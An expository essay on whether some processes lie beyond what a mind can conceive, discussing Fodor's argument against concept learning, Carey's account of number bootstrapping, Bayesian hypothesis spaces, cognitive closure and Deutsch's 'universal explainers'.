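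Some other rule works if and only if there are finitely many sizes of infinity between that of the whole numbers and that of the real numbers. The standard axioms of set theory (ZFC) don't determine whether this is true, so nobody can use them to prove that the problem is learnable or that it isn't. One of the finite sets available to the learner always has all the probability, so the difficulty doesn't come from a missing hypothesis.

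Bang and Cho object that the usual definition counts any mathematical function from samples to sets as a learner, even if no physical device could carry it out. A real instrument has limited precision, so it reports only which of countably many bins a number falls into. The learner can number the bins and use the rule for whole numbers, so three draws are again enough.

This changes the problem into an easier one. The learner now names a finite set of bins, each of which can contain infinitely many numbers. With a ruler marked in thousandths, it could name every bin from 0 to 1 and succeed without any data. Bang and Cho accept that the original theorem still holds for learners with infinite precision, but their argument gives good reason to think that no physical learner will ever face the original problem. They also show that a computer can determine whether some learner can meet a given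 standard, if the amount of data is fixed, there are finitely many possible environments and hypotheses, and suitable finite constraints describe what the learner can physically do.

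## Could some processes be beyond what a mind can conceive of?

Even if a program could generate every process in nature, a mind may lack the concepts to state what that program does, just as an agent that knows only constant biases can't consider that a coin alternates. People seem less limited than this agent, since they have come up with ideas as remote from everyday life as genes and curved space-time. Philosophers and psychologists disagree about whether such ideas are really new to the minds that form them, and whether people could eventually form every idea they might need.

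### Fodor's argument against learning concepts

The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued from 1975 on that nobody can learn a new concept by testing hypotheses. Suppose a child works out what the invented word "flurg" means by watching an adult sort objects into flurgs and other things. She guesses that flurgs are green, then that they are square, and finally that they are either green or square, which fits every case. But to test this last guess, she already had to have the concept "green or square". She has learned which of her concepts goes with the word, but she has not gained a new one.

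Deigan (2021), in *Don't Trust Fodor's Guide in Monte Carlo*, lays out the argument in numbered premises. In outline, it goes as follows:

1. If people learn concepts, they do it by testing hypotheses.
2. To learn a concept C in this way, a person has to confirm a hypothesis about which things are C.
3. Nobody can form that hypothesis without already being able to express C.
4. So nobody can learn C by testing hypotheses, and therefore nobody can learn it at all.

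Fodor defended the first premise by arguing that there was no other theory. The blog post *nativism rationalism and empiricism* (2014) quotes him as saying that every theory of learning so far explains how experience fixes beliefs, not how people acquire concepts. This is true of Bayes' rule, which describes how to revise beliefs given new evidence.

Concepts that people can define are an obvious exception. *50,000 Innate Concepts* gives the example of someone who builds the concept of a bachelor from "man" and "unmarried". Fodor considered this exception in 1975, but he came to think that very few words have such definitions. He therefore concluded that nearly all the concepts behind single words are innate, including the concept of a carburettor. By 2008 he allowed that people might acquire concepts through changes in the brain that don't count as learning, but he still held that concept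 learning was impossible.

Deigan's own reply concerns the third premise. A beginner at darts may hit the bull's-eye by luck without having the ability to hit it. Similarly, Deigan argues, a mind that generates hypotheses partly at random may happen to form one it could not have formed at will, and can then test it. This seems right as an account of how someone could acquire a concept. But a random process also has a limited range of possible results, which must include the new concept.

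Laurence and Margolis (2002), in *Radical Concept Nativism*, think that most replies to Fodor fail because they stay too close to his way of setting up the problem. They deny that learning a concept must mean confirming a definition. A child can start to think about foxes by remembering roughly what they look like and assuming that something hidden inside makes them foxes. This takes an inborn tendency to make such assumptions about animals, but no definition of a fox.

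### Learning to count

The psychologist Susan Carey has the best-known account of how a mind could go beyond its starting concepts. In *The Origin of Concepts* (Carey, 2011), she asks how humans, alone among animals, can create concepts such as electron, cancer and infinity. In *On Learning New Primitives in the Language of Thought* (Carey, 2014), she argues that children begin with rich innate concepts, that some later concepts differ radically from these, and that a process she calls Quinean bootstrapping, after the philosopher W. V. Quine, can produce the new ones.

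Counting is her main example. Infants can keep track of three or four objects and roughly compare larger quantities, but neither ability lets them represent exactly seven. A two-year-old may recite "one, two, three, four" without knowing what the words mean. Over the next year or so she learns what "one" means, then "two", then "three", but if you ask her for five toys she still grabs a handful. Then she notices that moving one word along the list goes with adding one object, and soon she can use all the number words she knows.

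Georges Rey objects in *Innate and Learned* that analogy and bootstrapping require the expressive power they are supposed to create. To notice the connection between "the next word" and "one more object", the child must already be able to think of both and link them.

A computer model that Steven Piantadosi, Joshua Tenenbaum and Noah Goodman published in 2012 helps to settle what each side has right. Their simulated learner starts with a few abilities. It can recognize a set of one, two or three objects, take an object out of a set, go to the next word in the counting list, and apply a rule to that rule's own results. The learner uses Bayes' rule to choose among all the rules it can build from these, with a prior that favours short ones. With little data it prefers rules that use only the first few number words correctly, as young children do. With more data it adopts a rule that amounts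 to this:

*If there is one object, say "one". Otherwise, take one away, find the word for the rest, and say the next word.*

To count three toys, the learner takes away one, then another, leaving a single toy, which it labels "one". It then works back up, getting "two" for two toys and "three" for three. The same rule works for seven toys, although the learner started with no concept of exactly seven.

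Rey is right that the learner could have expressed the rule from the start, since it already had all the parts. But it couldn't count until it put them together, so Carey also seems right that the learner can now do something with numbers that it couldn't before.

### Hypotheses under consideration and hypotheses within reach

Perfors (2012), in *Bayesian Models of Cognition*, distinguishes a learner's explicit hypothesis space, which contains the hypotheses it is actually considering, from its latent hypothesis space, which contains all those it could represent. She compares a learner to an English typewriter with unlimited paper. The pages typed so far are explicit, and everything anyone could type on the machine is latent. *The Tempest* is in the latent space even if nobody has typed it, but a painting by Vermeer and a poem in Russian are not.

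On this view, learning means moving hypotheses from the latent space to the explicit one and then testing them. Only an inexplicable accident could enlarge the latent space, because if some rule or process explained how new hypotheses get in, everything it could add would already belong to a larger latent space. Similarly, a typist who can swap the keys for Cyrillic ones could always have typed the Russian poem, with one more step.

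Perfors concludes that Fodor's point is "true but trivial". All our concepts are innate in the sense that our brains could always represent them, though we couldn't always use them. The blog post *fodor on concepts* (2013) agrees that induction can't expand the hypothesis space it works on, and adds that even Quine, who thought nearly everything comes from experience, accepted this.

The boundary of the latent space matters a great deal for an agent that needs the true process among its hypotheses, even if "trivial" is a fair comment on carburettors. If the process lies outside that boundary, no experience will help unless the agent changes. Fodor's argument doesn't show where the boundary is.

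A mind might be able to conceive of a very wide range of processes, because a few general operations can be enough to build an enormous range of hypotheses. Combinatory logic, a branch of mathematics from the 1920s, needs only two operations, called K and S. K takes two inputs and returns the first. S takes three inputs x, y and z, applies x to z and y to z, and then applies the first result to the second. Combining S and K can produce every function that a Turing machine can compute. Piantadosi has since proposed that minds might build their concepts in a similar way. For forecasting, a hypothesis only has to give probabilities to observations, and if those probabilities are computable, some combination of S and K gives them. This holds even if, as a critic could object, a string of Ss and Ks isn't about electrons or anything else.

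### Are there permanent mysteries?

Some facts are out of reach only because the evidence has gone. *Intellectual Humility and the Limits of Conceptual Representation* (2018) gives the example of whether the number of T. rex was odd. We can ask this question, but we will never know the answer. The paper contrasts this with facts we couldn't even ask about, because we couldn't represent them in thought or language at all.

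Several philosophers think there must be facts that human minds can't conceive of. Noam Chomsky distinguishes problems, which people could in principle solve, from mysteries, which their minds are unable to solve. Fodor wrote that any finite mind has some built-in structure, so there are bound to be "thoughts that we are unequipped to think". Colin McGinn named this condition cognitive closure. *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure* (Vlerick and Boudry, 2017) quotes his definition, which says that a type of mind is closed to a property if its ways of forming concepts can't lead it to grasp that property. His main example is whatever property of the brain produces consciousness. He thinks consciousness has an ordinary scientific explanation that people will never find.

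Much of the support for this view comes from comparing humans with other animals. A dog will never understand electrons or prime numbers, however long it lives. The human brain also evolved, and Steven Pinker points out that there was no selection pressure for a brain that could understand the whole universe if our ancestors could reproduce without one. Every other species we know of has limits like these, so it would be surprising if ours did not.

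McGinn also argues, more specifically, that people can understand something only by breaking it into simple elements and finding laws for how these combine, as chemists do with atoms, and that consciousness doesn't result from parts of the brain in this way. If he is right about both, people will never understand consciousness. But he supports the second claim largely by describing how baffling consciousness seems to us.

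The philosopher Daniel Dennett replied that dogs and monkeys can't understand questions about electrons, so electrons don't baffle them, whereas people can ask how the brain produces consciousness. This weakens the comparison for McGinn's own example, consciousness, but it doesn't apply to facts we can't even ask about. In a 1991 review that Vlerick and Boudry quote, Dennett also criticized McGinn for declaring a limit without looking at the concepts that the sciences of the mind had recently developed.

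In *Darwin's Dangerous Idea* (1995), Dennett argued more generally from a claim that Chomsky and Fodor both accept, that people can understand an unlimited number of sentences. He reasoned that for any given problem, some possible book of short, grammatical sentences must contain the best statement of the solution, and people could read it. This argument seems too quick, because someone can follow every line of a long proof and still not see why the theorem is true. And if the book needs new words, it has to explain them in words the reader already understands, which brings back Fodor's question of whether the old concepts are enough.

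### Extending a mind with tools

Vlerick and Boudry argue that McGinn confuses two kinds of closure. People are representationally closed to something if they can never produce a true theory of it, and psychologically closed to a theory if they can never grasp it intuitively. Quantum mechanics allows a particle to be in two places at once, which nobody can picture, yet physicists use the theory to make very accurate predictions. So people can have a theory even if they never grasp it intuitively. McGinn accepts that people have access to the strange theories of modern physics, so he can't easily treat bewilderment about consciousness as evidence that no true theory of it is available to them.

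Boudry, Vlerick and Edis (2020), in *The end of science*, add that the comparison with dogs concerns only what an unaided brain can do. Our eyes can't detect X-rays or ultraviolet light, but film and other instruments turn them into something we can see. Writing extends memory in a similar way, and mathematics and computers extend reasoning. No climate scientist could work through a model of the Earth's climate in her head, and probably no single physicist understands every detail of the discovery of the Higgs boson, but groups with the right equipment can do both. A mathematician can't picture a tesseract, the four-dimensional version of a cube, but can work out how many corners and edges it has. (A cube has 8 corners and 12 edges. Moving it into a fourth dimension doubles the corners to 16, and gives twice the edges plus one for each original corner, so 32.)

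Boudry and colleagues stress that people can combine these tools without any obvious limit. They also expect that any limit on science would be a gradual slowdown, with each discovery harder to make than the last, rather than a sudden stop. Anyone who claims that a mystery is permanent should therefore have to show that no possible combination of tools would bring us closer to solving it.

This demand is reasonable to make of McGinn, who says that one particular question is beyond us, but less reasonable to make of someone who claims only that some such questions exist. Infinitely many combinations can still leave things out. Adding even numbers never gives an odd one, and Perfors's typewriter can produce infinitely many pages, none of them in Russian. Vlerick and Boudry acknowledge that they have refuted an argument for closure but haven't shown that human minds are open to everything.

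### Are people universal explainers?

To rule out permanent mysteries, we would need a reason to think that the combinations leave nothing out. Deutsch claims to have one in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), where he argues that people are "universal explainers", who can understand anything that any being could understand.

Part of Deutsch's case comes from the theory of computation. A universal computer can run any program, and a person with a pencil and enough paper can do whatever a universal computer does. Deutsch holds that a universal computer could also simulate the brain of a more intelligent being, because that brain would be a physical system. The being could therefore have no thoughts that we couldn't have in principle. It could only think faster or remember more, and we could catch up by building faster machines with more memory.

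The weak step in the argument is the move from running a program to understanding what it does. In 1996 Yurii Rogozhin described a universal Turing machine that needs only 22 rules, each of which gives the mark to write, the direction to move and the state to enter next. If someone trained a dog to follow these rules on a long enough strip of squares, the dog could carry out any computation, given enough time. It could even simulate a physicist thinking about electrons, but it still wouldn't understand electrons.

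Deutsch could answer that people not only follow rules but also invent and criticize explanations. That is surely an important difference between people and dogs. But his conclusion would then no longer rest on the universality of computers. He would need a separate reason to believe that people can invent every explanation, and the fact that they have invented many new ones isn't enough.

He does offer one. If there were a region of reality we could never explain, he argues, it could affect the part we do explain, and our explanations would then be no better than stories about gods. This seems too strong. Newtonian astronomers were right about most of the movement of Mercury's orbit, and they would have been just as right if they could never have conceived of general relativity.

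The claim that people can understand every explanation also depends on what counts as an explanation. If an explanation is something a person could understand, the claim is true by definition. If it is a program much shorter than the data it predicts, the claim is substantive but much less certain. A program of a billion bits takes up as much space as about 125 long novels. It might be far shorter than its data and still have no structure that a person or group could make sense of.

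### Simulating, predicting and understanding

Part of the dispute comes from treating simulating, predicting and understanding a process as the same thing. Simulating a process means following its rules from a given starting point to produce what it would produce. Predicting it means giving good probabilities for what a real instance will do, before it happens. Understanding it means at least knowing which features matter and what would be different if they changed.

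A universal computer with enough memory and time can simulate any computable process, but only if it has the right program. Universality means the computer can run that program, but it doesn't help find it. There are about 10^301 strings of 1,000 bits, so searching for a program of that length by trying them one by one is hopeless.

Prediction also requires the starting state and a fast enough computer. Take a number between 0 and 1, double it at each step, drop any whole part, and record whether the result is below one half. This rule is simple. In binary, doubling and dropping the whole part just removes the first digit after the point, so to predict the 100th result you need the 101st digit of the starting number. If your instrument measures only the first 11 binary digits, you can predict ten results, and after that you may do no better than guess. Having the true process among your hypotheses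 doesn't help at that point, because you don't know the starting number precisely enough.

People can fail to understand a process even when it is easy to simulate and predict. In a game called Langton's ant, an ant moves on an endless grid of white squares. It turns right on a white square and left on a black one, then flips the square's colour and moves forward one. For about 10,000 steps its path looks chaotic, and then it begins to repeat a pattern of 104 steps that carries it away in a straight line forever. It has ended up doing the same from every other starting grid that anyone has tried with finitely many black squares. A computer can predict each step, but nobody has proved that the repeating pattern must always appear, or explained why it seems to.

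In *The end of science*, Riegler (1998) treats science as a way of organizing experience to make predictions. He describes computers as carrying out "externalized deductions" that are free of some limits on human reasoning. This may be enough for someone who wants only predictions. But if the aim of science is understanding, a correct simulation that nobody can interpret falls well short of that aim.

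### A process too large to write down

An agent can simulate a process only if it has enough memory. Suppose it wants to forecast 300 yes-or-no variables, such as whether a patient has each of 300 symptoms. If it assumes nothing about how the variables are related, it needs a separate probability for all but one of the 2^300 possible combinations, since the probabilities must add up to one. That makes about 2 × 10^90 parameters. The observable universe contains roughly 10^80 atoms, so each atom would have to store about 20 billion parameters.

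At 50 variables, the table has about 10^15 entries, around the top of the usual estimates for the number of connections in a human brain. A thousand times more memory would let the agent handle only ten more variables. More data wouldn't help much either, since a billion patients would show at most a billion of the combinations.

Assumptions make the problem manageable. If all 300 variables are independent, 300 parameters are enough. If each variable depends only on the one before it, the agent needs 599 (one for the first and two for each of the others). Scientists can forecast many things because the processes behind them have this kind of structure. But an agent that considers only structured processes leaves out nearly all the distributions over 300 variables.

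Nature is unlikely to contain a process with 10^90 independent parameters, because something would have to fix them all. But a simpler process can still have more relevant detail than an agent can store, especially when the agent is a small part of its world. In this sense, some processes are certainly beyond any given mind, even if it has all the concepts it needs and knows exactly what kind of table it would have to fill in.

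### Could anyone tell that a process is inconceivable to them?

Missing concepts would be harder to detect. In *What Can We Know About That Which We Cannot Even Imagine?*, Wolpert (2022), who proved the no-free-lunch theorems, compares people to a paramecium. This single-celled organism can't conceive of a question, let alone know which questions it is failing to ask. There might likewise be questions that people can't conceive of.

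Wolpert thinks that human language is far more limited than we usually suppose. Mathematics is ultimately formulated in human language, so he asks whether it is deeply limited too. Every theorem and scientific law ever written down is a finite string of symbols from a finite alphabet. This may be because finite strings are enough to describe reality, or because they are what social apes developed to communicate with one another. In the second case, our science would consist of finite strings even if describing reality required something more.

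He doesn't think we can settle whether anything is beyond our imagination. Nobody can prove it by fully describing an example, because the example would then be within our imagination. Failing to find an example proves nothing either, since we would fail whether or not one existed.

An agent can have good reason to believe that its language leaves out some processes, without being able to describe any of them. For example, a coin has uncountably many possible biases, but a language has only countably many finite descriptions, so almost every bias has no description in that language. This gap does little harm to forecasts.

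Evidence that a particular process is inconceivable would have to be indirect. A person can refer to a process that she can't describe, for example as "whatever is producing these readings", and may find that every theory of it fails. Suppose she starts with a 10% probability that the answer is inconceivable to people, and thinks that if it is conceivable, there is a 50% chance each century that someone will find it. After two centuries of failure, the probability that it is inconceivable has risen to 31%. If she instead thinks a conceivable answer has a 10% chance of being found each century, the probability has risen to only 12%. As with failed searches for rival theories, the strength of the evidence depends on how likely the search was to succeed, which we don't know for the hardest questions.

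People have sometimes been too quick to infer permanent limits. *Visibility Theory* (2026) quotes a 1930 lecture in which the mathematician David Hilbert recalled that the philosopher Auguste Comte had chosen the chemical composition of the stars as an example of an unsolvable problem. Within a few decades, Gustav Kirchhoff and Robert Bunsen had found how to determine it from starlight. Hilbert concluded that Comte had failed because there are no unsolvable problems. But Comte could state his question and lacked only a way to get the evidence, so his mistake is only weak evidence about questions that nobody can state. Hilbert was also too optimistic about mathematics. Kurt Gödel had announced the first of his incompleteness theorems in the same city the day before, and in 1936 Church and Turing showed that no algorithm can decide which statements follow from given axioms.

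Another forecaster's success would be more useful evidence. If a machine predicted the readings almost perfectly while everyone else's forecasts were no better than chance, we would know that the readings have a pattern and that something can represent it. If we could examine the machine's program, we would have a representation of the process too, though perhaps not one we understood. Without the program, we would still know that our list was missing a good hypothesis, but not whether we could have thought of it with more time.

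We can be sure that an agent that describes coins only by a constant bias cannot conceive of a coin that alternates between heads and tails, because our language can describe both the agent and the sequence. To reach the same conclusion about itself, the agent would need a language that can express alternation, but then it could consider that the coin alternates.
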